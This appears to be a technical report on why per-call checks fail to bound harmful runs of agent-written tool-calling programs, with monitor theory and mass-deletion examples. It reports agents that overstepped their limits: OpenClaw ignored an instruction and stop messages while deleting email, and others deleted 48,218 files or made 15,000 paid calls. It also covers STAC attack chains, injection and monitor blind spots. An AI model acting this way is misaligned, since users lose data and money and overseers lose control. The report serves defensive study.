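# How individually safe tool calls combine into harm in programs written by AI agents

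## Typed bindings and the programs that agents write to call them

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to outside services, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system, so that it can act on them. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Ordinary software around the model, called the host, reads the request, carries out the operation and returns the result. The first agents made their tool calls one at a time. Many agents now write a short program that may make one call or a thousand before returning anything to the model. The usual check examines each call on its own, so every call can pass while the program as a whole empties a mailbox or sends private data to an outsider.

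### Tool calls, one at a time

Varda and Pai's *Code Mode*, the 2025 post that introduced the technique at the cloud company Cloudflare, explains how a tool call works. A model produces tokens, which stand for words or pieces of words. It is also trained to produce two special tokens, with no equivalent in text, that mark the start and end of a tool call. Between them, the model writes a short message in JSON, a text format for structured data, with the tool's name and arguments. In the post's example, the tool is `get_current_weather` and the argument is a location, Austin, Texas. When the model produces the closing token, the software running the model stops it. The agent then queries the weather service, and the answer (93 degrees Fahrenheit, sunny) goes back into the model's input between another pair of special tokens.

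Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never executes anything. The host application runs a loop. It sends the model the user's message and the list of tools, runs the calls the model requests, appends the results to the conversation and sends everything again, until the model stops requesting calls, usually because it has an answer. In this report, a direct call is one that the model requests individually and whose result it sees before choosing the next. Models can request several direct calls in one turn, as OpenAI notes in its guide to function calling, but all the results pass through the model before the next turn begins.

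### Bindings and schemas

A tool's schema describes the tool precisely enough for a machine to call it, by declaring the names, types and allowed values of its arguments and results. OpenAI and Anthropic both use JSON Schema, a standard notation for writing schemas. A weather tool's schema might require a text field called `location` and a `units` field set to either "celsius" or "fahrenheit", and forbid any other field.

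When a program makes the calls, each tool appears in it as a typed function. OpenAI and Anthropic still call these functions "tools", and Cloudflare's current documentation calls them "connector methods". Cloudflare's older term, "binding", is the most useful of the three. Varda and Pai use it for a live object in a program's environment that gives access to one private resource without giving access to the network. A binding, then, is a typed function given to an agent's program so that it can use one operation of an outside service.

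A typed binding has two halves, a schema and a function on the host. Cloudflare's *Create a durable Code Mode runtime* builds a small one, `notes.createNote`. Its schema requires a single field, `text`, and its host function writes the note to storage. The agent's program can trigger that function but has no access to its workings.

Bindings can be far wider than this. *Code Mode*, a later post by Carey on the Cloudflare blog, describes a server that gives the program a single function, `cloudflare.request()`, which takes a method and a path and provides access to more than 2,500 operations. The example that follows uses only narrow bindings, so whatever goes wrong in it does not come from a function that broad.

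### An office agent

Imagine an agent that helps an employee with mail and simple staff questions. It has five bindings.

| Binding | What it does | Limits on a call |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.search(query)` | returns the ids of all messages that match | `query` is text |
| `mail.read(id)` | returns one message | `id` names a message in the mailbox |
| `mail.delete(id)` | deletes one message | `id` names a message in the mailbox |
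| `mail.send(to, body)` | sends one message | `to` is in the company directory, which includes outside contractors |
| `staff.averageSalary(group)` | returns the average salary of the people listed | the host refuses groups under five |

The mailbox holds 12,000 messages. Of these, 900 are old newsletters, and the user asks the agent to delete them.

With direct calls the model would search once, read 900 ids, and then write out 900 delete requests, singly or in batches, with a confirmation coming back for each. An agent-written program does the same work in a few lines of JavaScript:

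```js
async () => {
  const ids = await mail.search("category:newsletter older_than:1y");
  for (const id of ids) {
    await mail.delete(id);
  }
  return { deleted: ids.length };
}
```

`await` makes the program wait until a call has returned. This program makes 901 calls (one search and 900 deletions). It is correct as long as the query matches the 900 newsletters and nothing else.

Cloudflare's *Code Mode* documentation page describes such code as a compact plan that can loop over results, branch on them, filter them and pass them from one call to the next. Cloudflare still marks Code Mode as experimental. OpenAI lists its own, newer version among the additions in GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026.

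The vendors' main reason for having agents call tools through programs is cost. In a direct loop, every intermediate result enters the model's input, often only so that the model can copy part of it into the next request. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports that on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, programs cut the billed input by roughly 38 percent with no change in accuracy. On another benchmark, where each turn needed only one or two calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8 percent. Programs save money when a task needs many calls, so developers have the most reason to use them on tasks where a mistake would repeat most often. Varda and Pai also favor programs because models have seen code from millions of real projects in training but only a contrived set of tool calls.

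### One execution, step by step

The newsletter program takes much the same path in all three vendors' systems.

The model first writes the code, which in Cloudflare's system it does inside an ordinary tool call. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the model receives one outer tool, `codemode`, whose only field is a string of code, so the outer call's schema accepts any program. The model learns about the bindings from TypeScript declarations, which the software generates from the bindings' schemas and the model can look up as needed. The model writes JavaScript in Cloudflare's system, as do OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's models write Python.

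The code then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the outside. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* specifies that each program runs in a fresh runtime with no direct network access, no general file system and no means of starting other processes. Anthropic uses a container without internet access. Cloudflare blocks the standard functions for opening connections unless the developer supplies a controlled route. The main security argument for this design is that the bindings are the only way out, at least by default, so a developer can list everything the program can access.

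When the program reaches `mail.search`, it pauses and sends the call out of the sandbox as a message with a name and arguments. The host executes the call using credentials that the program never receives. Varda and Pai describe supervising software that holds the access tokens and adds them to each outgoing request, so the model cannot write code that leaks a key.

The result goes back into the program, where `ids` now holds 900 values. For each id, the program sends a deletion call out of the sandbox, the host executes it, and the program continues. No model is involved in these steps. When the loop ends, the program returns `{ deleted: 900 }`, and the model receives only that result, without any of the ids or messages. If the query had also matched a few hundred invoices, the model would have received a higher count and no other sign of the mistake.

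### Where the host can see the calls

The host is better placed than the model to check tool calls. All three systems let the host inspect a call before it runs, though they do so in different ways.

OpenAI runs the program on its own servers, and the developer's tools run in the developer's application. A response can contain a `program` item with the full source code, a `function_call` item for each call the program is waiting on, and at the end a `program_output` item. The application executes the calls and returns the results, and the program resumes. The newsletter program deletes messages one after another, so it would pause 901 times for the application to return a result. If a program issues calls in parallel, the application receives several at once. Programs may also call tools that OpenAI hosts, such as a code interpreter, which the application does not execute.

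Anthropic's flow is nearly the same. The code pauses while the application receives a `tool_use` block with the tool's name and arguments and sends back a result. If the application takes longer than about four minutes, the call fails inside the program with a timeout error.

Cloudflare puts the inspection point in its own runtime, which runs as part of the developer's application. The runtime intercepts every connector call before the connector executes it. It logs the call's method, arguments and, in most cases, result, along with an identifier for the execution and the call's sequence number within it. This log is close to a complete record of a run, the ordered sequence of calls made in carrying out one task. Because the runtime intercepts calls before they execute, a developer can also have it hold a call until a person approves it.

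OpenAI and Anthropic attach a `caller` field to each call. It identifies whether the model made the call directly or a program did, and which program. OpenAI's `caller_id` matches the identifier of the `program` item, and Anthropic's `tool_id` matches the identifier of the block that started the code. With OpenAI, the application must return the field unchanged with the result, because the service uses it to resume the right program. The host can also use the field to group calls by program. The field contains no count or history, so a developer who needs those has to keep them separately, and has to join the records when one task uses several programs or mixes programs with direct calls.

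The developer sets a second field, `allowed_callers`, in a tool's definition before anything runs. By default a tool accepts only direct calls, but the developer can allow calls from programs as well, or from programs alone. For the office agent, the developer could open `mail.search` to programs and keep `mail.delete` direct, which is also what OpenAI advises by default for operations that change things. The program above would then fail because it would have no delete function. OpenAI lists in a table which callers "can" invoke a tool, while Anthropic writes that its model, Claude, "is guided" to use one route or the other. A developer who relies on the restriction for safety would be wise to check the `caller` field on each incoming call and refuse any that come by a disallowed route.

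### What a schema checks

A schema specifies the form of one call: the type of each argument, which arguments are required, and which values they may take. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a model may break the schema by passing the word "two" to a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. To prevent this in direct calls, Anthropic offers a setting, `strict: true`, which restricts the model at each step to tokens that keep the call valid.

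JSON Schema can also express ranges, such as a minimum and maximum for a number or a minimum length for a list. Anthropic lists numerical bounds, text lengths and minimum list lengths above one among the constraints that strict mode doesn't support. A strict schema therefore can't require at least five people for `staff.averageSalary`, so the host has to enforce that rule in code.

Anthropic does not support strict tools for calls from programs. Its documentation gives no reason, but a likely reason is that strict mode constrains only the tokens that the model writes. In `mail.delete(id)`, the model writes only a variable name as the argument, and the value is filled in later, when the code runs.

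According to Cloudflare's *Code Mode API reference*, the tool adapter in the package's main entry point does not validate inputs against their schemas, but the connector for the AI SDK, a popular framework, does. The browser version uses the schema only to produce the declarations that the model reads. A binding can therefore have types that nothing enforces when the program runs. OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions for each call in their own application, even when the call comes from a hosted program, and this advice also applies to the other two systems.

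Suppose the host validates every call against its schema without error. For `mail.delete`, this confirms that `id` identifies a message in the mailbox. The schema doesn't account for earlier deletions, so a program could delete all 12,000 messages and every call would pass. It doesn't cover the order of calls either, so `mail.send` is checked the same way whether it is the first call of a run or follows 300 calls to `mail.read`. And `body` is valid text whether the program composed it or copied it from a private message.

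## Why checking each call does not bound a whole run

Most safeguards for agents examine one call at a time. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call this the dominant way of authorizing what agents do. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the defenses that ship with agents as rules that mostly test a single call or prompt. Every call can pass such checks even when the run as a whole is unacceptable. This problem has a mathematical cause, and writing a better check for individual calls doesn't solve it.

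### The runs that a per-call check admits

A call here means a binding together with particular arguments, so `mail.delete(17)` and `mail.delete(18)` are different calls. A per-call check allows or refuses each call by looking at that call alone. If A is the set of calls it allows, a run passes when every call in it belongs to A. The set of passing runs is therefore all the finite sequences that a program can build from members of A, usually written A*.

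A* is closed under repetition, reordering and joining. If a run passes, it still passes when the program repeats some of its calls or makes them in another order, and two passing runs placed end to end also pass. This is because the check tests only whether each call is in A, and none of these changes adds a call from outside A.

Suppose a developer has a requirement for whole runs, and one of these operations turns acceptable runs into an unacceptable one. Every call in the unacceptable run also appears in an acceptable run, so the check can't stop the unacceptable run without also stopping an acceptable one. Replacing a simple rule with a language model that judges each call doesn't help if the model is given only that call.

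Suppose the office agent has a limit of 900 deletions per task. A run with one deletion stays within the limit, but a loop that repeats the call 901 times exceeds it. Deleting message 17 again removes nothing new, but the check allows `mail.delete` for all 12,000 ids, so the loop can delete a different message each time.

Whether a program violates a ban on sending after a private read depends on the order of its calls. A program that sends a meeting notice and then reads a private message complies, but one that makes the same two calls with the same arguments in the reverse order does not.

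For a limit on what the calls disclose jointly, the operation that matters is joining. One run asks for the average salary of six people, and another asks for the average of five of those six. Each reveals only an average, but together they give the sixth person's salary by subtraction. (The pairing of harms with operations is not exclusive. Joining two runs of 500 deletions also breaks the limit of 900.)

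Per-call checks completely enforce some requirements. For example, a run satisfies "Never send to an address outside the company directory" exactly when each of its calls does. Similarly, a check that allowed `mail.delete` only for the ids of the 900 newsletters would protect the invoices in every possible run. But per-call checks fail for requirements that depend on how many calls there are or on what happened earlier in the run.

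Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranks monitors by what they record about the past. A monitor here is trusted code outside the agent's program that intercepts each call before it executes and can block it. The highest-ranked monitors keep the full history. The lowest are "memoryless" monitors, which have a single state and treat a given call the same way every time. A per-call check is memoryless. Fong proves that a monitor that can distinguish more histories can enforce strictly more policies. Even a monitor in the middle of the ranking, which records which events have occurred but not their order, can enforce a rule such as "no sending once a private read has happened".

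### What a monitor of single runs can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what a monitor can enforce by keeping a record of a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to violate a policy. Such a monitor can use the steps so far, but not what the program will do next or would have done with different inputs.

Any policy that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. A violation must be permanent, because the program might stop at any moment and the monitor can't wait for a later step to correct it. And every violation must show up after finitely many steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens.

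Schneider gives the example of a rule very close to the office agent's: no Send after a FileRead. A two-state monitor can enforce it. The monitor starts in a state that permits everything and moves to the second state at the first file read. The second state has no transition for a send, so an attempt to send ends the run. A deletion limit works similarly, except that the monitor's state is a count of deletions and the violation is the 901st. Basin and colleagues (2012) note that history-based access control in general belongs to the enforceable class. Rules like these, which permit or forbid a call depending on earlier calls in the run, are sequence-level policies.

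Pandey and colleagues compared guards with and without memory on a calendar task, using an agent based on the open model Qwen3-30B. Each disclosure was permissible, but the user had consented to only a limited amount of disclosure in total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure reduced it to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. The test covered only one synthetic task, and a second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, although the per-action guard could have missed a violation by that model too.

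Schneider's result sets a limit on what monitors can enforce, so a policy that meets the three conditions may still be unenforceable in practice. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by halting a program, because the clock keeps running. A monitor must also see every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and keep its records where the program can't alter them. The host of an agent-written program is well placed to do all three, since every call leaves the sandbox through it. The developer still has to identify every operation that counts as a send, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside a system. The list is easy to check with five narrow bindings, but much harder with one function that gives access to 2,500 operations, like the one on Cloudflare's server.

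### Requirements that concern sets of runs

Some requirements can't be enforced by any monitor that sees one run at a time. Schneider's example is the absence of information flow. Whether a secret influences a message depends on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for such requirements. An ordinary property is the set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all runs it can produce is one of those acceptable sets. "No network write after a file read" is an ordinary property. A limit on the average response time across all runs is a hyperproperty, since one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

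Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the difference with a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. This system satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets, because it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. If runs are removed until the system always outputs the secret bit, it violates the policy, even though every remaining run was also a run of the original system. Removing runs can never make a system violate a safety property.

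Pandey and colleagues apply this to agents, using the example of a scheduling assistant. The user lets it share which slots are free, but not why the others are busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same slot holds a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, so neither run contains a fault, but comparing them shows that the offer varied with something the user had not agreed to share.

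They then prove that if a monitor judges each run on its own and never raises a false alarm, it can't detect any violation of this kind, however it reaches its decisions. Any run agrees with itself, so a system consisting of only that run complies with the policy. Flagging the run would be a false alarm in that system, so the monitor can't flag any run.

A test with nine language models as judges is consistent with the theorem. When the judges were shown the scheduling runs one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked a step in 3 of its 30. When they were shown both runs together, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. These results do not show that agents commonly leak in this way, and an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 80 scheduling episodes found no leak. But no monitor of single runs could have certified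 that result without raising false alarms.

Developers have some ways around this limit. They can compare runs, either as the agent works or in an offline audit, but a language model's answers also vary by chance, so for a real agent the comparison gives only statistical evidence. They can have the assistant compose its offer from the free/busy view alone, so that the offer does not depend on the reasons for busy slots. Or they can enforce a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce rules of this kind. One such rule is "no sending after a private read", which also blocks messages unrelated to what the program read.

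An agent-written program, unlike a series of direct calls, exists as text before its first call, so a tool can analyze it before it runs. Schneider's limits do not cover such tools, because the text holds information about runs that haven't happened. Schneider left open how much power this analysis adds.

### "Direct calls compose too"

The closure argument applies just as well to an agent that makes its calls one by one as to an agent that writes programs, so a critic could say that programs add nothing to the problem.

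The critic's logic is right, and agents that choose each call separately do have the problem. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless until the last one. The eight agents they tested carried out the harmful goal in 91.2 percent of cases on average.

Writing programs changes how many calls an agent makes, how fast it makes them, and how much of the run the model sees. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that call tools directly with agents that write programs to call them, using ten servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Agents making direct calls often needed dozens of turns for a task, while those writing programs completed most tasks in a single execution.

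Both kinds of agent did similarly good work in most settings, but the program-writing agents did worse on some three-server tasks, typically because their code missed a conditional branch. The direct-call agents could recover from such mistakes by looking at intermediate results and trying again. The study used GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1, which are old by now, and newer models may miss fewer branches. But newer models still don't get the intermediate results unless the program returns them.

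In a direct loop, the model informally monitors its own run, though the success rate of the harmful chains suggests that it does this poorly. It still catches some mistakes, and a person watching the conversation can step in between calls. When a program makes the calls, neither the model nor the person can step in until the program finishes or something outside it intervenes.

### "The binding was too broad"

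Another objection is that a harmful combination of calls only reveals a badly designed binding. The principle of least privilege holds that each party should have the minimum access its task requires. By that principle, if an agent could delete the whole mailbox, the developer gave it too much access and should narrow the binding.

This is often good advice, because narrowing a binding shrinks A and therefore the set of runs that a program can build. In the mailbox example, a function that could delete only newsletters would have prevented the worst outcome, the loss of the invoices, without a sequence-level policy.

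But narrowing the bindings can't allow one run and block another when both make the same calls. An assistant that answers mail has to read and send messages, and narrowing either binding doesn't control the order in which a program uses them. Similarly, if the developer raises the salary binding's minimum group from five people to ten, a program can still work out one person's salary by asking about eleven people and then about ten of them. To rule out the bad runs by narrowing alone, the developer would have to remove calls the task needs.

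*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same point about sending email. The call is not malicious in itself, and whether to allow it depends on the messages, tool results and approvals that led to it. Schneider uses least privilege to argue for richer policies, because a definition of "minimum access" that depends on the application's state can fit the task more closely than a fixed list of permissions.

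### "The service can check for itself"

A service can use its own records to check each call against earlier ones. The mail service could count deletions and refuse the 901st. The salary service could log queries and refuse one that, combined with earlier ones, would single out a person.

The office agent's bindings already depend slightly on earlier calls. `mail.delete` accepts an id only if the message is in the mailbox, so a second attempt to delete message 17 fails because of the first. The runs that pass are therefore not quite all of A*. This check prevents a program from deleting the same message twice, but it does not limit how many messages the program deletes.

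The objection is correct, but it supports the main point. When the mail service refuses the 901st deletion, it does so because of the 900 before it. The service is enforcing a policy on the whole sequence by counting deletions, which a check that sees only one call can't do. Fong describes a related effect in the theory. If each event carries its position in the sequence, a monitor with less memory can enforce everything that a full-history monitor can, because each event then includes part of the history.

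It still matters which service holds the state, because each service has a record of only the calls made to it. If a program copies a figure from the payroll system into an email, neither the payroll system nor the mail service has a record of both the read and the email. Detecting the transfer requires joining their records, and the host is the obvious candidate to do that.

A developer also can't assume that a service enforces the policy at all. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) discusses τ-bench and τ²-bench, two benchmarks for tool-using agents in which some write tools are designed to accept any well-formed call, even one that the domain's policy forbids. The policy exists only in a document that the model is told to follow. These are test environments, so they can't show how common such tools are elsewhere, but any service that checks only the form of its input would also accept forbidden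 calls.

### Sandbox escape, prompt injection and confused deputies

The harms discussed here need no sandbox escape, because every effect passes through a binding that the developer supplied. In a sandbox escape, by contrast, the program reaches things that no binding offers. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It places sequences of individually harmless calls at the boundary between the agent and its tools, and treats the point where decisions become actions as a different boundary.

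The MCP study by Felendler and colleagues tested how much isolation achieves by itself. They ran four attacks on agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with the adversary controlling part of a tool server. Agents reported success while returning wrong results, got stuck in endless loops, and in one case created an unauthorized administrator account with full access. Several attacks succeeded without escaping the sandbox, and two of the four affected only the agents that wrote programs. Because every attack involved a malicious server, the study provides little evidence about how often agents cause harm by accident. It does show that a program in a working sandbox can still do a good deal of harm using only its permitted capabilities.

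Prompt injection is a cause of harm, which may or may not take the form of composition. In an injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or a message, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Those instructions may lead to a harmful sequence of calls or to a single bad call that a per-call check can catch. The nine judges in the study by Pandey and colleagues were very ineffective on the scheduling runs, but they all blocked an injected request to forward data to an outsider in all 30 trials.

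Harm can also occur without an attacker. *Reason Less, Verify More* describes customer-service agents that cancel a non-refundable reservation or change a passenger count against the rules. The model misapplies the policy, and the tool raises no error. A newsletter query that also matches invoices is a similar mistake, which a loop repeats for each invoice. A defense that only looks for planted instructions would miss both mistakes.

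The last of these neighboring problems is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Unlike ordinary users, the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, so a user who named the billing file for this output could make the compiler overwrite it. University of Texas lecture slides on the paper trace the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote on the user's behalf, but the access check passed because of the system's permission.

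A single request can cause that harm, and the way to prevent it is to check whether the person who made the request has the authority to make it. That check would not protect the mailbox, because the employee is entitled to delete any message in it and every deletion would pass.

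## Mass deletion through a single-item delete

The employee may delete any message in the mailbox, and losing almost any one would be a nuisance at worst. Harm by repetition occurs when the effect of each call is acceptable but the total effect is not. A call is permitted if it passes the host's checks, whereas its effect is acceptable if the user wants it or could easily live with it. One wrongly deleted invoice is usually a small mistake, because the sender can supply another copy. Wrongly deleting eleven thousand messages is a serious loss, even if each deletion is an equally small mistake.

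An ordinary bug in a loop is enough to cause this harm.

### A filter that stays undefined

Suppose all 900 newsletters come from one address. The agent writes a cleanup program that builds its search query from a settings object, so that it can add more filters later.

```js
async () => {
  const rule = { from: "news@example.com" };
  const parts = [];
  if (rule.sender) parts.push("from:" + rule.sender);
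  const ids = await mail.search(parts.join(" "));
  for (const id of ids) {
    await mail.delete(id);
  }
  return { deleted: ids.length };
}
```

The program stores the address under the name `from` but looks it up under `sender`. In JavaScript, reading a missing field gives `undefined` rather than an error. The `if` statement treats `undefined` as false, so the program adds no filter. Joining the empty list of filters gives an empty string, and the program calls `mail.search("")`. If an empty query matches every message, as it does in many search functions, the program receives 12,000 ids instead of 900 and makes a valid delete call for each one. The first sign of the error available to the model is the result `{ deleted: 12000 }`, which the program returns after deleting all the messages.

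The line that causes the mass deletion looks like careful programming because it skips a filter that has no value. A simpler program that always added the filter would have searched for "from:undefined", found nothing and deleted nothing.

The host should probably reject an empty `query`, which would stop this program. But if the program had also added the filter `older_than:1d`, the query would have passed that check and still matched nearly the whole mailbox. A type checker would catch the wrong field name before the program ran, but it might miss a field that is absent from data the program fetches later. Neither check examines the calls to `mail.delete`, which contain no errors.

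Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a real loss that also involved a variable, through a fault it calls a "variable collision".

### Other faults in ordinary loops

A program can also go wrong by paging through a list while deleting from it. Suppose the search returned messages in pages of 100, oldest first, and the user wanted to delete the 900 oldest. The program fetches page 1, deletes everything on it, fetches page 2, and continues to page 9. But once the first hundred messages are gone, the next hundred move up to page 1, and page 2 starts at message 201. The program skips a hundred messages each time, so it deletes messages 1 to 100, 201 to 300 and so on, up to 1,601 to 1,700.

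That makes 900 deletions, but 400 of them removed messages that should have stayed, and 400 old messages are still there. Checking the total would not reveal this, because the user expected 900 deletions. The original newsletter program avoids this fault because it collects all the ids before it deletes anything.

Retrying a call is risky when the call is not idempotent, meaning that making it twice has a different effect from making it once. `mail.delete(17)` is safe to repeat, but a binding called `mail.deleteOldest()` would not be, because each call removes a different message. If a deletion succeeds but its confirmation is lost, a retry may remove a second message. Anthropic's timeout could cause the same problem, because a slow call fails inside the program while the application may still complete it. A program that retries each of 900 such calls up to three times could delete as many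 as 3,600 messages.

The third fault is to treat an error as "no match". Suppose the user wants to delete old messages that nobody answered, and the program runs these two lines for each one:

```js
const replies = await mail.search("reply_to:" + id).catch(() => []);
if (replies.length === 0) await mail.delete(id);
```

The `catch` replaces any error with an empty list, which keeps the program from crashing. If the mail service starts refusing searches after the first 200, every later message appears to have no replies, and the program deletes it. The loop may cause these refusals itself, since services often refuse requests that arrive too fast.

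A person deleting 900 messages by hand would also make mistakes, but probably scattered ones. A mistake in a loop can affect every pass.

### Three incidents from 2026

Three incidents show the speed and scale at which an agent can repeat actions. The first two agents used a shell or a script with general access to files, and the third had direct access to databases. The incidents are therefore not evidence of a failure of typed bindings.

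On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described how the open-source agent OpenClaw had started deleting messages from her inbox (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until told to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to fit the model's input limit. Yue wrote that the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

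The agent ran terminal commands that searched Gmail and trashed messages. A comment in one command reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue sent the agent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last being "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

The number of deleted messages is uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives it as "hundreds", in a summary marked as AI-generated. The cause is also in some doubt. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent later told Yue it remembered the instruction and had violated it. Models' accounts of their own earlier behavior are unreliable, so Yue's explanation still seems likelier. If it is right, the size of the inbox both removed the safeguard and gave the agent more messages to delete.

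The second incident became public in September 2026, when a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

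The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote another script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. By the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to in the working project, but left the junctions in place.

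The script logged 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were files in the old mirror, so about 87 percent of the deletions were of the wrong files. A simple check on each call might not have helped, because a file reached through a junction has a path that begins with the mirror's folder. A rule that allowed deletions only inside the mirror would have permitted all of them unless it resolved each path to its real location.

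The agent then told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. As Antipov points out, nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

The third incident involved no reported deletions. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, described it in a September report, *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions.

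This agent could read and write the company's billing databases directly, far broader access than a narrow binding gives. Churchill describes a "recursive reasoning loop", so the model may have chosen each attempt rather than writing a program to repeat them. If so, having the model decide at each step did not stop the repetition.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, presents 188 cases in which other agents caused damage without an attacker. Public cases don't reliably show how often typed bindings lead to such damage, because agents that use these bindings are newer and their failures may attract less attention.

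### Why the loss can outgrow the count

Deleting 12,000 messages can be much more than 12,000 times as bad as deleting one, partly because a mass deletion can remove every copy of the same information. In the September incident, the project's history was in a folder called `.git` inside the project. A developer can normally restore deleted files from that history, and can restore the history itself from a copy on another machine. But the script damaged the history in the same run that deleted the files, and the developer had no up-to-date remote copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. If the script had deleted the same number of project files but left `.git` alone, the developer could probably have recovered much of the work.

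Deletions can also become permanent if recovery takes too long. Suppose the employee can find and restore 40 deleted messages an hour, and the mail service empties its trash after 30 days. Restoring 900 messages takes less than three working days. Restoring 12,000 takes 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, so the service would destroy many of them first. In this example, the employee permanently loses any messages beyond the number they can restore in 30 days.

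Speed matters too, because people can limit a loss only if they notice it in time. At its speed, the September script would have deleted about 84,000 files in the three minutes that Yue spent typing messages to OpenClaw. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud records a call in its activity log within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data a day later. An alarm based on billing data would come too late to stop an agent that spends $50,000 in under an hour.

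### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the employee is leaving the company and asks the agent to empty the mailbox. A correct program searches for everything and makes 12,000 deletions. It makes the same calls as the run with the undefined filter, but does no harm because the user wanted the mailbox emptied. No monitor can distinguish the two runs from the calls alone. It also needs information about the task, such as how many deletions to expect. A fixed limit of 900 only approximates what the user would accept, and it would block this legitimate request.

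Now suppose the agent deletes only 50 messages, and one of them contains the only signed copy of a contract. That deletion is unacceptable by itself and the other 49 add nothing to the harm, so this isn't harm by repetition. A per-call check could prevent it if the host knew which messages were vital, but a limit on the number of deletions would have to be absurdly low. SmarterArticles describes a similar case from research on overeager coding agents, in which Claude Code was supposed to clean up some files and deleted the only copy of a production credentials file.

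The answer changes if all 50 messages contain copies of the same contract. The agent could safely delete any one of them, but deleting all 50 loses the contract. This is harm by repetition, even though the number is small. It also shows that "acceptable" has to be judged against the mailbox as it was before the run. If each call were judged against the mailbox at the time of that call, only the last would look bad, because it deletes the only remaining copy.

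Finally, suppose the agent deletes 400 messages a day for 30 days, with each day's work as a separate task. The user might accept the loss of any one day's messages, but the 30 runs delete 12,000 in total. The definition covers this case only if it applies to the whole month rather than to each task, and a monitor that resets its count after each task would allow every deletion. The slow pace gives people a chance to notice, though the user may have set up the daily cleanup on purpose, in which case there is no problem to notice.

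A more exact definition therefore has to state its scope, such as one task or one month. Within that scope, a set of calls does harm by repetition if each call would have been acceptable as the only one made from the initial state, but the user would not accept their combined effect.

### Single-item and bulk deletion

A developer may offer a single-item delete because it looks safer than a function that can delete many messages at once. It is somewhat safer when the model calls tools directly, since the model would have to write 12,000 separate requests to empty the mailbox. When the agent writes a program, a three-line loop can do the same thing, even though the binding looks as harmless as before.

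An explicit bulk delete can do more damage in one call than a single-item delete, but depending on what the call contains, it may also show the extent of that damage before it runs.

| Binding | Most that one call can delete | What the call reveals before anything is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| `mail.delete(id)` | one message | one id |
| `mail.deleteMany(ids)` | every message listed | the full list, and so its length |
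| `mail.deleteMatching(query)` | every message that matches | the query, but not how many messages match |

If the faulty program had used `mail.deleteMany`, the host would have received a single request containing 12,000 ids. A schema can set a maximum length for a list, so an ordinary per-call check could have rejected the request before any messages were deleted. With `mail.deleteMatching`, the host would have received an empty query and would have had to run the search itself to find out how many messages it matched.

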